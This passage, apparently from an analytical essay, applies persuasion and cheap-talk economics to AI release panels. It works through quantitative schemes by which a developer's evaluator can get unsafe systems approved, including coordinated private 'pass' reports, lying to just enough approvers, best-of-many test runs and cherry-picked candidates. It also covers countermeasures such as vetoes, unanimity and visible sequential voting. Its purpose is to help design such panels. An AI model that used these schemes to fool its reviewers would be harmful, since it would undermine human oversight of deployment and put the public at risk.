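A later version, *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), instead assumes that voting for the sender's proposal makes an approver personally worse off. An approver whose vote never affects the outcome would therefore rather not accept. The evaluator then can't guarantee approval unless at least one approver would have accepted the system alone, without persuasion.

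Whether this describes a company depends on which vote has worse consequences for the reviewer there. A reviewer who signs off a system that later causes harm may lose their reputation or their job. But on the day of the vote, it may be more uncomfortable to reject a product that everyone else wants to launch. A reviewer who expects to be outvoted might then accept just to avoid the argument, which is the behaviour the evaluator needs.

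### How different thresholds help the evaluator

Private reports become useful again when the approvers need different amounts of evidence. Take the product lead, chief scientist and head of safety from the earlier example, with thresholds of 40%, 60% and 90%, and a rule of two of three. The best public test targets the chief scientist, so it gives the product lead more evidence than they require. Chan and colleagues show how the evaluator can shift the surplus evidence from the easiest approver to the hardest. With these thresholds, their formula gives the following scheme:

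| Who hears "pass" | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Product lead and chief scientist | 48.3% | 28.6% |
| Chief scientist and head of safety | 51.7% | 0% |
| Product lead and head of safety | 0% | 2.5% |
| Nobody | 0% | 69.0% |

An approver who hears "pass" belongs to one of two possible pairs and can't tell which. The head of safety, for example, is usually paired with the chief scientist, when the system is certainly safe, and occasionally with the product lead, when it is certainly unsafe. Averaging over the two cases, the head of safety is exactly 90% confident that the system is safe. The product lead is exactly 40% confident and the chief scientist 60%. Whenever one approver hears "pass", exactly one other does too, so each of their votes is decisive. They have already taken this into account and still accept.

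The panel deploys 51.7% of systems, compared with 50% under the public test and 53.3% under private reports to sincere approvers. The gain is small because the head of safety is hard to convince. If the head of safety's threshold were also 60%, the panel would deploy 57.7%.

On larger panels, the evaluator tries to convince more than k approvers, starting with the most lenient, and may leave out the strictest. If every approver needs persuading, the probability of deployment stays below 1 and falls as the quota rises. A few very lenient members weaken a panel even if its other members are strict, because the evaluator can form several majorities that include the lenient ones.

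### Unanimity and vetoes

Under a unanimous rule, the only winning group is all the approvers, so the evaluator can't randomize over which group to persuade. Each approver can assume that everyone else has accepted, because otherwise their own vote makes no difference. Bardhi and Guo show that it doesn't matter whether the reports are private or public. When the approvers would all agree if they knew the truth, the evaluator does as well as if it faced only the strictest of them.

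They also consider approvers who care about different things. One regulator might worry about hacking and another about privacy, and a system could be safe in only one of these respects. Suppose that the evaluator must show each approver evidence about that approver's concern only, and that problems in different areas tend to occur together. The evaluator may then divide a panel that must approve unanimously into as many as three groups. The most lenient approvers get no useful evidence and approve anyway. Those in the middle get partial evidence. The strictest may learn the complete truth about their own area, which is more than they would need to give their own approval. The evaluator tells them this much because the others will accept weaker evidence of their own if they know that a strict colleague is fully informed.

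Restricting the evidence like this protects the panel more when the rule is not unanimous. The evaluator can then no longer guarantee approval, and Bardhi and Guo find that all the approvers are better off. They also show that an evaluator facing a unanimous rule prefers a smaller group, because an extra approver can only make approval harder to get, which is not true under a fixed quota.

A company that finds unanimity too strict could give one approver a veto. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, study panels where some votes count for more than others. They prove that, with sincere approvers, the public test is the evaluator's best option if and only if someone has a veto. This is because every unsafe deployment then requires a false pass to the veto holder, who will tolerate only a limited number of them. In the original two-of-three example, giving any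 one member a veto would cut the coordinated scheme from 75% to 60%.

A large block of votes protects much less against manipulation than a veto does. In one of their examples, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve the purchase of a start-up. The shareholders think it has a one-in-three chance of being profitable and want at least a one-in-two chance before they approve. One shareholder has three votes, four others have one each, and approval takes four votes. The chief executive can get approval 91.7% of the time, partly by persuading only the four small shareholders. If the big shareholder buys a vote from a small one, the deal can't pass without the big shareholder, and the figure drops to 66.7%, the same as with a public report.

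Strategic voting also reduces the benefit of private reports on weighted panels, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. In Kerman and Tenev's example, three panel members have six votes each, three have five, and a proposal needs 17 votes to pass. The prior is again one third. With private reports, the proposal passes 93.3% of the time if voters are sincere and 76.2% if they are strategic. The evaluator again reaches the lower figure of 76.2% by ensuring that no voter is pivotal, so the doubts about votes that never matter apply here too.

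### Voters with information of their own

So far the approvers have known only what the evaluator tells them. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study a large electorate in which each voter also has a little private information about which policy is better. Voters have different thresholds, and a few support one side whatever the facts. Without outside influence, a modern version of Condorcet's theorem applies, and a large electorate almost always chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth. Neither a public report nor private reports that are independent of one another can change that.

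An evaluator can manipulate these approvers by sending them correlated private reports. Heese and Lauermann prove that a sender can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which nobody gains by changing only their own vote). The sender can even make a large electorate choose the wrong policy almost every time. To do so, it usually tells every voter the truth. With a small probability, it instead sends nearly everyone an empty message and tells a few voters the opposite of the truth.

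The manipulation works because strategic voters treat a close result as evidence about the messages. The vote tends to be lopsided when everyone has received a clear message and close when nearly everyone has received an empty one. A strategic voter considers the case where their vote decides the outcome. The result is close in that case, so they conclude that the messages were probably false and vote against the one they received. Usually the messages are true, but most open-minded voters still reason this way, so the wrong policy wins.

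The sender doesn't need to know the voters' preferences or private information, and needs almost no commitment power. But the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the electorate chooses correctly, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium voters will follow. Heese and Lauermann argue that the manipulated equilibrium is more robust, since small changes in how others vote barely affect the best response of anyone who received a clear message.

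The proof concerns very large electorates, but the paper's numerical examples suggest that the method can work with fairly few voters and when many of them are sincere. For three approvers, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a little independent knowledge is enough to stop an evaluator who controls everything else they hear from manipulating them.

### Do people vote this way?

Laboratory experiments give some support to both models. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey put people into juries of three or six. Each jury had to decide whether a hidden jar was red or blue, with both equally likely. Each juror privately drew one ball, whose color matched the jar's 70% of the time.

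When a red verdict required unanimity, a strategic juror who drew a blue ball should sometimes have voted red. Their vote mattered only if everyone else had voted red, and that would be evidence that the jar was red. The theory predicts that such jurors will do this 31% of the time in juries of three and 65% in juries of six. The actual jurors did it a little over a third of the time in the small juries and a little under half in the large ones. Many people voted against their own evidence, but the size of the jury affected them less than the theory predicts.

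On a safety panel, this behaviour could be dangerous. An approver with a worrying private report might still accept, reasoning that a system everyone else has accepted must be safe. That can't happen in the running example, where a "fail" proves that the system is unsafe, but it can happen when safe systems sometimes fail the tests.

Other experiments fit the strategic model less well. Kerman and Tenev list more than a dozen that observed sincere voting. One of these, by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa (2014), is close to the two-of-three case. Each person voted alongside two computers and knew the rules the computers followed. To vote well, they had to work out what it would mean if the computers disagreed. Between 50% and 80% of people failed to vote optimally, depending on how much feedback they got. Most struggled to learn from votes they had to imagine, but they could learn from the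 computers' votes when they saw them before choosing, and they did much better.

Heese and Lauermann cite evidence from outside this kind of puzzle that voters adjust to their circumstances at least some of the time. The evidence comes from a laboratory study of the swing voter's curse by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) and a study of shareholder votes by Maug and Rydqvist (2009).

Experts on a release panel have more at stake than students drawing coloured balls, and more time to think. But their problem is harder, because the experimenters told the students how their information was produced. To see through the 75% scheme, a head of security would need to know how the evaluator decides what to put in the lawyer's memo, and how that depends on what the evaluator puts in the security memo. Few approvers know this about their colleagues' briefings. For a small panel whose members get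 separate reports and vote at the same time, it therefore seems safer to plan around the sincere model and to assume 75% rather than 60%.

Esponda and Vespa's result also suggests an easy precaution. Approvers could vote in turn, in a random order that the evaluator can't predict, with each vote visible to the rest. Under the 75% scheme, an approver who saw a colleague reject the system would know it was unsafe and reject it too. An unsafe system would then be approved only if the one approver who heard "fail" voted last, and the probability of deployment would drop to 45%.

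## Reports that nobody can check

So far the evaluator has committed to its test and its reporting rule in advance. Now suppose that it commits to neither and its reports are cheap talk. It has tested the system in private, knows whether the system is safe, and can tell the approvers anything it likes.

### Why a public "pass" persuades nobody

In the running example, the prior is 30% and the threshold is 50%. Suppose the evaluator makes one statement to all three approvers. If they accepted after "pass" and rejected after "fail", the evaluator would always say "pass", because it wants deployment whether or not the system is safe. The approvers know this, so their estimate stays at 30% after a "pass", and they reject.

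Choosing words more cleverly doesn't help the evaluator. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017) studies senders whose preferences are known and don't depend on the facts. Such a sender uses only the messages that serve it best, so every message it sends must serve it equally well. The beliefs these messages produce average to the audience's prior belief, so at least one message leaves the audience no more optimistic than before. If the audience can only accept or reject, and would reject without a report, that message leads to rejection, so all the other messages must lead to rejection too.

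Kamenica and Lin (2025) confirm in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the prosecutor whose numbers match the running example never wins a conviction with cheap talk.

This result depends on how much the two sides disagree. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel founded the study of cheap talk in 1982 with a model in which an expert knows a number, a listener chooses an action, and the two may disagree about which action suits the number. If they agree, the expert can reveal the number exactly. If they disagree a little, the expert can credibly say only which of a few ranges it falls in, and if they disagree too much, the expert can't credibly say anything. In the running example, an evaluator that would itself suffer from an unsafe release could be believed, but one that wants every system deployed can't.

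Talk can also become credible if the audience has a third option. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with each equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is good. The think tank values the first reform at 1, the second at 2 and the status quo at 0. It recommends the second whenever that is the good one, and one third of the time when it isn't. After that recommendation the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure, and adopts the second reform half the time. The think tank then expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to depart from its rule. A laboratory could advise a reviewer in this way if it had two candidate models, exactly one of them safe, but not if it had one model and the reviewer could only vote yes or no.

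### Lying to just enough approvers

Private statements can succeed where a public one fails. In *Persuading part of an audience*, Salcedo (2019) studies senders who need to persuade only some of their listeners, such as a politician who needs half the votes plus one or a job applicant who needs one offer. An evaluator is in the same position whenever k is less than n.

If the system is safe, the evaluator tells all n approvers "pass". If it is unsafe, the evaluator picks k approvers at random, tells them "pass" and tells the rest "fail". Each approver hears only their own message.

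A rational approver who hears "pass" becomes more confident that the system is safe, even knowing that the message may be a lie. Each approver always hears "pass" if the system is safe, and hears it with probability k/n if the system is unsafe, so the message is n/k times as likely when the system is safe. The evaluator has no reason to depart from the scheme, because it gets the k votes it needs whether or not the system is safe. When the system is unsafe, the evaluator can tell the other n − k approvers the truth because it doesn't need their votes.

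By Bayes' rule, a "pass" multiplies the odds of safety by n/k. The scheme works, and the panel deploys every system, if

prior odds × n/k > threshold odds

When two of three approvers must accept and each has a confidence threshold of 50%, the scheme works if the prior probability that a system is safe exceeds 40%. At exactly 40%, a "pass" leaves an approver indifferent, and in the running example an indifferent approver accepts. At a prior of 45%, a "pass" raises the odds of safety from 9:11 to 27:22, so an approver who hears it is 55% confident and accepts. The panel then deploys every system, including the 55% that are unsafe. At a prior of 30%, a "pass" raises confidence only to 39%, so the scheme fails.

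| Quota | Prior needed if the threshold is 50% | Prior needed if the threshold is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 of 3 | 40% | 85.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 50% | 90% |

The approvers with a prior of 80% and a threshold of 90% would resist manipulation under a two-of-three rule, because it works only if the prior exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. If only one of them had to accept, they would deploy every system. At a prior of 88%, they would deploy every system even under the two-of-three rule. If an unsafe release counts as nine points of damage and a blocked safe system as one, the panel would then cause 1.08 points of damage on average, compared with 0.88 if it refused every system.

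In the bottom row the required prior equals the threshold, so approvers accept only if they would have accepted without hearing anything. Unanimity therefore makes cheap talk completely ineffective. It did much less against an evaluator that committed to a weak public test. That evaluator got 60% of systems deployed under every quota.

The approvers must not be able to predict which of them the evaluator will deceive. If it always lied to the same two, those two would learn nothing from a "pass". But a division of labour can again replace random selection. Suppose each unsafe system has a single flaw, equally likely to be in any of the three approvers' fields. The evaluator could tell the truth to the approver responsible for that field and reassure the other two. All three would trust its assurances because they would know that it admits to problems in their own field.

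The scheme can fail unless the evaluator can commit in advance to how it will report. Suppose an approver who means to accept has a 1% chance of rejecting by mistake, a possibility Salcedo's model leaves out. An evaluator with an unsafe system would then want a spare vote, so it would tell the third approver "pass" too. The approvers would expect this, and "pass" would again carry no information. The same thing happens if the evaluator values a unanimous vote for its own sake, so an evaluator that cares only about reaching the quota is easier to believe.

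### What a test fixed in advance would change

It seems natural for approvers to demand that the evaluator fix its test and reporting rule beforehand. Using the earlier formulas for commitment, the outcomes for two sincere votes out of three are:

| Arrangement | Deployed, prior 30% | Panel right, prior 30% | Deployed, prior 45% | Panel right, prior 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement, nothing fixed | 0% | 70% | 0% | 55% |
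| Private statements, nothing fixed | 0% | 70% | 100% | 45% |
| Public test, fixed in advance | 60% | 70% | 90% | 55% |
| Private reports, fixed in advance | 75% | 55% | 100% | 45% |

At a prior of 30%, demanding that the evaluator commit to a reporting scheme backfires if the reports stay private. Without commitment, the panel doesn't believe the evaluator and deploys nothing. Commitment makes the evaluator believable, and it then gets unsafe systems deployed in 45% of all cases. At a prior of 45%, the demand changes nothing, because the evaluator already gets every system deployed and would commit to the same scheme. Under commitment, coordinated private reports get every system deployed from the same prior at which cheap talk starts to work, so the evaluator gains from commitment only below that prior.

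Approvers do better if they also restrict what the evaluator can commit to. At a prior of 45%, insisting on one public test reduces unsafe deployments from 55% of all cases to 45%. Banning randomness in the test would help far more. Kamenica and Lin consider a prosecutor who can commit to an investigation, but only one that always gives the same result for the same facts. Since the only possible facts are guilt and innocence, he can reveal everything or nothing, so he reveals everything and wins 30% of cases. An evaluator under the same restriction would also choose full disclosure. The restriction would be hard to enforce on red-teaming, where whether a session exposes a flaw is partly luck.

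Without commitment, listening to this evaluator can never improve the panel's decisions. Whatever the evaluator would say to get a safe system deployed, it can also say about an unsafe one, so both are deployed equally often. Approvers who would have rejected everything therefore gain nothing on average from listening, and they lose if the reports persuade them to approve.

### Strategic approvers

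Salcedo assumes that receivers care only about their own action and the facts. In his election example, voters want to have voted for a good candidate, whoever wins. The assumption fits a sincere approver, or a reviewer who expects blame for any unsafe system they approve, regardless of who else approves it.

In the two-of-three case, this scheme wouldn't fool a strategic approver, for the same reason that the 75% scheme wouldn't. After a "pass", their vote decides the outcome only if the system is unsafe, so they should reject it.

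The evaluator could try the repair that Kerman and colleagues found for private reports under commitment, which is to send k + 1 false passes instead of k, so that no vote is ever decisive. They don't apply it to cheap talk, and Salcedo doesn't consider strategic voters, but combining the two takes only a small calculation. The condition becomes

prior odds × n/(k + 1) > threshold odds

With two of three, the evaluator would have to tell everyone "pass" whatever the truth, and nobody would learn anything. Larger panels are again less well protected. With a threshold of 50%, the evaluator needs these priors:

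| Rule | Sincere approvers | Strategic approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 of 5 | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| 5 of 9 | 35.7% | 40% |
| 11 of 21 | 34.4% | 36.4% |
| 51 of 101 | 33.6% | 34.0% |

Both columns approach one third, Salcedo's figure for a large electorate. The evaluator can't do better than the right-hand column if sincere voting must be in each approver's interest. When cheap talk works, it gets every system deployed, and the limit Kerman and colleagues proved for commitment reaches 100% at exactly these priors.

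The doubts about votes that never matter apply here too. So does the problem with mistakes, because an evaluator with one spare vote would still want another. For a panel of three, it is again safer to assume sincere voting and therefore plan around 40%.

### An evaluator that is independent some of the time

Most real evaluators fall between full commitment and pure cheap talk. A developer may publish a protocol and usually follow it, but pressure its test team when a launch is at stake. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this situation. The sender announces an official test, which an institution carries out. With some fixed probability, the institution is independent and reports the test's actual result. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses what the institution reports. The receiver can't tell which case occurred.

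The model applies to the public test in the running example, where approvers accept a "pass" only if at most 3/7 of unsafe systems get one. Suppose the test team is independent 80% of the time, and management dictates a "pass" the other 20%. Interference alone then passes 20% of unsafe systems, so the official test has to be stricter, with a false-pass rate of 2/7 instead of 3/7. The overall false-pass rate is still 3/7, and the probability of deployment is still 60%.

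The evaluator can keep this up until the team is independent only 4/7 of the time (about 57%), when the official test has to be perfect to make up for the interference. If independence falls any further, even a perfect test is not enough to persuade anyone, and deployment drops from 60% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a "collapse of trust" and prove that whenever the sender's interests conflict with the receiver's, some prior and level of independence will produce one.

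When reports are private, the evaluator's team doesn't need to be independent as often. If management interferes in a two-of-three case, it needs to send only two false passes and can tell the third approver the truth, as in Salcedo's scheme. The coordinated scheme then still achieves its 75% as long as the team is independent at least 5/14 (about 36%) of the time.

The receiver of a report sometimes does better when its source is less independent. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report. The firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two thirds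 of the time, a vague report would no longer persuade the firm to invest 2, so the leader orders a fully revealing one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

This benefit requires a middle option that the evaluator would settle for, such as a limited release, so a panel that can only accept or reject doesn't get it. In the running example, the approvers are right 70% of the time under the public test, whether the test team is fully, partly or not at all independent.

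### A neutral go-between

Approvers might instead ask a trusted third party, or mediator, to take the evaluator's report in confidence and advise the panel according to a published rule. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares mediation with direct conversation, in which the two sides can talk for as many rounds as they like. It proves that with one sender, one receiver and two possible actions, a mediator can't make either side better off than it could be in the best equilibrium without one. A mediator can sometimes help outsiders whom the decision affects, and with three actions it can help both sides at once.

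Their theorem has a single receiver, so it doesn't settle what happens with n approvers. In fact, it stops being true with three. Take the running example with its 30% prior, where cheap talk gets nothing deployed, and suppose that a mediator follows this rule:

- With probability 3/8, it tells all three approvers "pass" if the evaluator has reported "safe", or two at random if the evaluator has reported "unsafe".
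- With probability 5/8, it tells one random approver "pass" after a report of "safe", and nobody after a report of "unsafe".

The evaluator gets deployment 37.5% of the time whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. An approver hears "pass" with probability 7/12 if the system is safe and 1/4 if it isn't. Hearing "pass" raises the approver's belief that the system is safe from 30% to exactly 50%, and a sincere approver accepts. The mediator makes the evaluator better off and the panel worse off, since the panel is now right 55% of the time instead of 70%. The mediator sometimes sends "pass" to only one approver, who is bound to be outvoted, solely to make the other passes more believable. An evaluator talking to the approvers directly couldn't do this, because it would always send a second "pass" to get the system deployed.

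Changing the approval rule wouldn't help the panel, because any mediator that gave safe systems a better chance of approval than unsafe ones would give the evaluator a reason to report every system as safe. It remains an open question what a mediator could achieve by comparing reports from two or more evaluators.

### Approvers who want different things

A public statement failed in the running example because the approvers all wanted the same thing. If their interests conflict, an evaluator can win with a public statement even without commitment. In the example of the three division heads, only one of whom will benefit from the system, the evaluator won two votes by publicly naming a division that would not benefit. It gets two votes whichever division it names, so it has no reason to lie.

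Schnakenberg (2015) shows in *Expert advice to a voting body* that an expert's advice can leave every voter worse off on average under any voting rule that allows collective preferences to form a cycle, with one majority preferring X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X. A veto prevents such cycles because every winning group must include the veto holder, whose own preferences don't form a cycle. If the head of division A had a veto, the evaluator would never name A. The head of A would then see only a one-in-three chance of benefiting, however the evaluator chose between the other two names, and would reject.

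A later paper, *The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg 2017), compares three remedies: competing experts, votes on one issue at a time, and a rule that the expert may only endorse or oppose. None removes the problem completely, but the third avoids the worst manipulation and still allows useful advice. In the division heads example, the evaluator would endorse every system, so all three heads would learn nothing from the endorsement and would reject. A release panel could adopt this rule for unverifiable claims, though it would be a strange rule for test results that somebody can check.

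*Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* (Jeong, 2017) finds that an expert's simple statement can lead even voters who have their own information to ignore that information and vote as the expert wishes.

Conflicting interests among listeners can also keep a sender honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that adding a second listener can make a public statement more or less credible than a private one. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends this to Crawford and Sobel's setting. Suppose an evaluator wants both the product lead and the head of safety to respond in proportion to the true risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, but one always wants to respond 0.5 too weakly and the other 0.5 too strongly. In private, the evaluator would exaggerate the risk to the first and play it down to the second, so neither could believe the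 report. In public, any distortion that corrected one response would make the other worse, so the evaluator can credibly state the exact risk.

A second listener can also prevent honest communication. If the product lead agreed with the evaluator and only the head of safety was biased, the evaluator could tell the product lead everything in private but could tell the two of them nothing in public. Goltsman and Pavlov find that combining public and private statements often conveys more than either alone. None of these arrangements keeps an evaluator honest if it wants everyone to accept, because it has no opposing incentives to balance.

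### How people respond to cheap talk

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2017) reports an experiment close to the case of the partly independent evaluator. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue. One person, the sender, earned money if another guessed "red", and the guesser earned money for being right. The sender first chose a reporting rule, which the guesser saw. In different versions, this rule was binding 20%, 80% or 100% of the time. When it was not binding, the sender could secretly revise the message after seeing the ball.

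When messages could be false, the theory predicts a correlation between the ball and the guess of 0 when the rule binds 20% of the time, and 0.5 when it binds 80% or 100% of the time. The actual correlations were 0.09, 0.21 and 0.21. This fits a collapse of trust somewhere between 20% and 80%, but people conveyed much less information than they could have. In the 80% version, the messages that senders chose after seeing the ball carried no information, as the theory predicts for an evaluator that can say anything.

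Experiments with two listeners broadly support Farrell and Gibbons. In *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2014) found that adding a second listener changed what senders told the first in the way the theory predicts. They report that early departures from the theory tended to disappear with experience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues found that speaking in public made senders more honest, but much less so than predicted. A public meeting may therefore do less to keep an evaluator honest than approvers expect.

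In many experiments, senders reveal more of the truth than they would if they cared only about money. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, senders also do this when they write in ordinary language, but they exaggerate too, and the free text benefited them more than it benefited receivers. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016), the senders' messages were informative and the two receivers learned from them, but the receivers did no better than they could have without any messages.

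This habit of honesty is a risk for a panel that relies on its members to ignore a self-interested evaluator. In the running example, an approver who thinks that the evaluator reports at least four in seven unsafe systems as unsafe will accept a public "pass". If the evaluator in fact reports none of them as unsafe, the panel will deploy every system.

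## True results, selectively reported

If the evaluator's reports are verifiable, it can't lie, but it still chooses which tests to run and which results to show. How well the approvers can defend themselves against selective reporting depends on what they know about the results they don't see.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that an evaluator who can prove its results may end up revealing all of them. Suppose it has given a system a safety score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the approvers know that a score exists. The evaluator wants them to think the score is as high as possible. If it never disclosed anything, the approvers would assume the average, 5.5, so an evaluator with a 6 or more would rather show its score. Silence would then mean a score of 5 or less, which averages 3, so an evaluator with a 4 or 5 would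 show its score too. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with a 3 would disclose it, and then so would one with a 2. Only an evaluator with a 1 gains nothing by disclosing its score, and the approvers can infer that score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

In the running example, the reasoning takes one step. An evaluator with a safe system shows approvers the passing result, so approvers who see no result conclude that the system failed. The panel therefore deploys only the 30% of systems that are safe.

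This argument works only if the approvers know which results could exist. Suppose the prior is 80%, the threshold is 60%, and half of all evaluators run out of time before they can test anything. An evaluator with a failed test can keep quiet and pretend that it ran out of time too. Approvers then hear nothing about half of the safe systems and all of the unsafe ones, so an approver who hears nothing is 67% confident (0.4 / 0.6) that the system is safe and accepts. The panel deploys every system. Any innocent reason for withholding a result, such as commercial secrecy, lets an evaluator hide a failed test in the same way.

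The approvers also need to know which decision the hidden news would support. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) give the example of a centrist politician who will lose office if voters learn either that conditions call for a left-wing challenger or that they call for a right-wing one. Gieczewski and Titova argue that voters should infer nothing from his silence, because he wants to stay silent in both cases.

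### The best of ten runs

Repeated testing breaks the first of these conditions. Suppose safe systems always pass a test and unsafe ones pass 5% of the time. The evaluator runs the test ten times, with independent results, and shows the approvers only the best one. An unsafe system fails all ten runs with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the evaluator has a genuine pass to show about 40% of the time.

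With a prior of 50%, an approver who thinks the evaluator ran the test once will be 95% confident after seeing the pass (0.5 / 0.525). The correct figure is 71% (0.5 / 0.7). It falls further as the hidden runs add up:

| Runs | False-pass rate of the best result | Correct belief after a pass, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

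If the approvers knew that there had been exactly ten runs, unravelling would solve the problem. A safe system passes all ten, so its evaluator would show ten passes, and the approvers could reject anyone who showed fewer. But they don't know how many runs there were, and an honest evaluator who ran the test once can't prove that there weren't nine more.

In the running example, where the prior is 30%, an evaluator can report the best of up to ten runs without exceeding the 3/7 limit on false passes. If it openly reported the best of ten, it would get 58% of systems deployed, just under the 60% possible with the best public test fixed in advance. But if the approvers believe it ran the test only once, it has no reason to stop at ten runs, and with 50 it would get about 95% deployed. The 60% limit applies only when the approvers know the reporting rule and allow for it.

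### Different passes for different approvers

So far everyone has seen the same pass. The evaluator could instead give each approver a separate result. Whether this makes manipulation easier depends on where the results come from. The table gives the share of unsafe systems that get through, assuming that approvers take any pass at face value:

| What the approvers see | 2 of 3 must accept | 3 of 3 must accept |
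|---|---|---|
| The same pass, the best of 10 runs | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| A different pass each, all from one set of 10 runs | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| The best of 10 separate runs for each approver | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| A different pass each, all from one pool of 30 runs | 44.6% | 18.8% |

An evaluator with ten runs does best by showing the same lucky pass to every approver. If each approver insists on a result that no colleague has seen, the evaluator needs two lucky passes, which is much harder. The last two rows both use 30 runs. Any two passes are enough when the evaluator pools the runs, because it can give any pass to any approver, but when it has to keep a separate set for each approver, two passes in the same set secure only one approval.

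Separate passes are also more persuasive than they should be. An approver with a prior of 50% would become 99.8% confident after seeing two passes from what looked like two independent runs. If those were really the best two of ten runs, the approver should be 92% confident.

In practice, repeated runs are rarely independent. If one run misses a flaw, the next often will too, so ten runs may be worth only three or four independent ones. But the evaluator can also vary the test by changing the prompts, the scoring or the version of the system.

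### True messages to separate voters

Even approvers who know exactly what the evaluator has tested may not learn the truth, because a true report can be vague. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova (2021) studies a sender who knows the state of the world and sends each receiver a private message. Each message is a set of possible states that must include the actual one. The sender commits to nothing in advance, and each receiver acts on her own message alone, like a sincere approver. Titova proves that full unravelling, in which the receivers learn the state, is the worst equilibrium for the sender. In the best equilibrium, the sender does as well as it could with commitment.

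In the running example, suppose there are 100 equally likely types of system, 30 safe and 70 unsafe. The evaluator picks 30 of the unsafe types in advance and groups them with the safe ones. If its system belongs to this group of 60, the evaluator proves only that, perhaps by showing that the system passed a set of checks that only these types pass. An approver is then 50% confident that the system is safe and accepts. An evaluator with one of the other 40 types can't truthfully make the claim. The approvers assume the worst about any other message, so nobody gains by departing from the scheme. The panel deploys 60% of systems, the same as with the best public test.

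With private messages, each approver can have a different group of 60. The evaluator splits 45 unsafe types into three sets of 15 and assigns one set to approvers A and B, one to A and C, and one to B and C. Each approver's group then contains the 30 safe types and 30 unsafe ones, and each of the 45 unsafe types gets two votes. The panel deploys 75% of systems, the same share as under the coordinated scheme, even though the evaluator has made no commitment and every message is true.

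Titova's main application is an election in which the winner needs the votes of two people who want opposite things. The same setup fits a company considering whether to replace its current model. Models range from 0 (refuses nearly everything) to 1 (answers nearly everything), and the current model is at 0.5. The head of safety would like a model at 0.4, and the product lead would like one at 0.6. Both must accept the new model, and each accepts only if it seems closer to their ideal than the current one. The new model is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale.

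The evaluator can win both votes with private reports but not with a public one, because public evidence that the new model is closer to one voter's ideal is also evidence that it is further from the other's. The evaluator truthfully tells the head of safety that the model lies between 0.30 and 0.64. Averaged over that range, the model is as close to 0.4 as the current one is. It tells the product lead, also truthfully, that the model lies between 0.36 and 0.70. Both reports are true of any model between 0.36 and 0.64, so the evaluator wins about 28% of the time in a vote that it would always lose with a public report.

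Titova finds that more extreme voters are easier to persuade in this way because they are less satisfied with the status quo. A cheap-talk sender can't persuade voters this way. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024), a later version of the work, describes the politician as lying by omission.

This vote must be unanimous. Unanimity removed the advantage of private reports when the approvers would have agreed if they had known the facts, but here they would still disagree, and they vote sincerely. A strategic head of safety would reason that the vote matters only if the product lead accepts, which narrows the range to 0.36–0.64. On average, a model in that range is slightly further from 0.4 than the current one, so the head of safety should reject it. The latest version of *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) recommends making all political advertisements public.

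### Choosing what to propose

An evaluator can select systems as well as results. A laboratory usually has several candidate versions of a model and submits one. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study what happens when the person approving the choice knows that it was made from several candidates (*The Cherry-Picking Trap*).

In the paper's main example, a proposer privately sees eight possible policies and proposes one. A policy with characteristic x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and rejection is worth nothing to either. x is random with an average of 1, so a policy picked blindly would on average benefit both of them, and 86% of policies benefit both. With probability 1/4, the responder is informed, so she sees x and accepts only if the policy benefits her. Otherwise she sees only that there is a proposal.

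A responder who is never informed can trust a proposer who has up to three options. The proposer always picks the option with the highest x, which averages 1.83 with three options and 2.08 with four. With four options, the responder would lose on average by accepting, so she rejects everything.

When the responder is informed a quarter of the time, the proposer must choose between a greedy proposal, which only an uninformed responder would accept, and a moderate one, which an informed responder would accept too. If the uninformed responder always accepted, the proposer would be greedy too often, but if she always rejected, he would never be greedy and she would do better to accept. She therefore accepts at random, about 17% of the time. The proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, but only 34% of proposals succeed.

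Those figures imply that harmful proposals get through in only about 2% of cases, while the responder turns down beneficial ones in about 52%. Her suspicion protects her, but it leaves both players much worse off than if someone drew one of the eight policies at random. The proposer's average payoff is 0.58 instead of 0.90, and the responder's is 0.10 instead of 1.03. A laboratory that can't convince its approvers that it hasn't cherry-picked might therefore do better to let somebody else choose the candidate.

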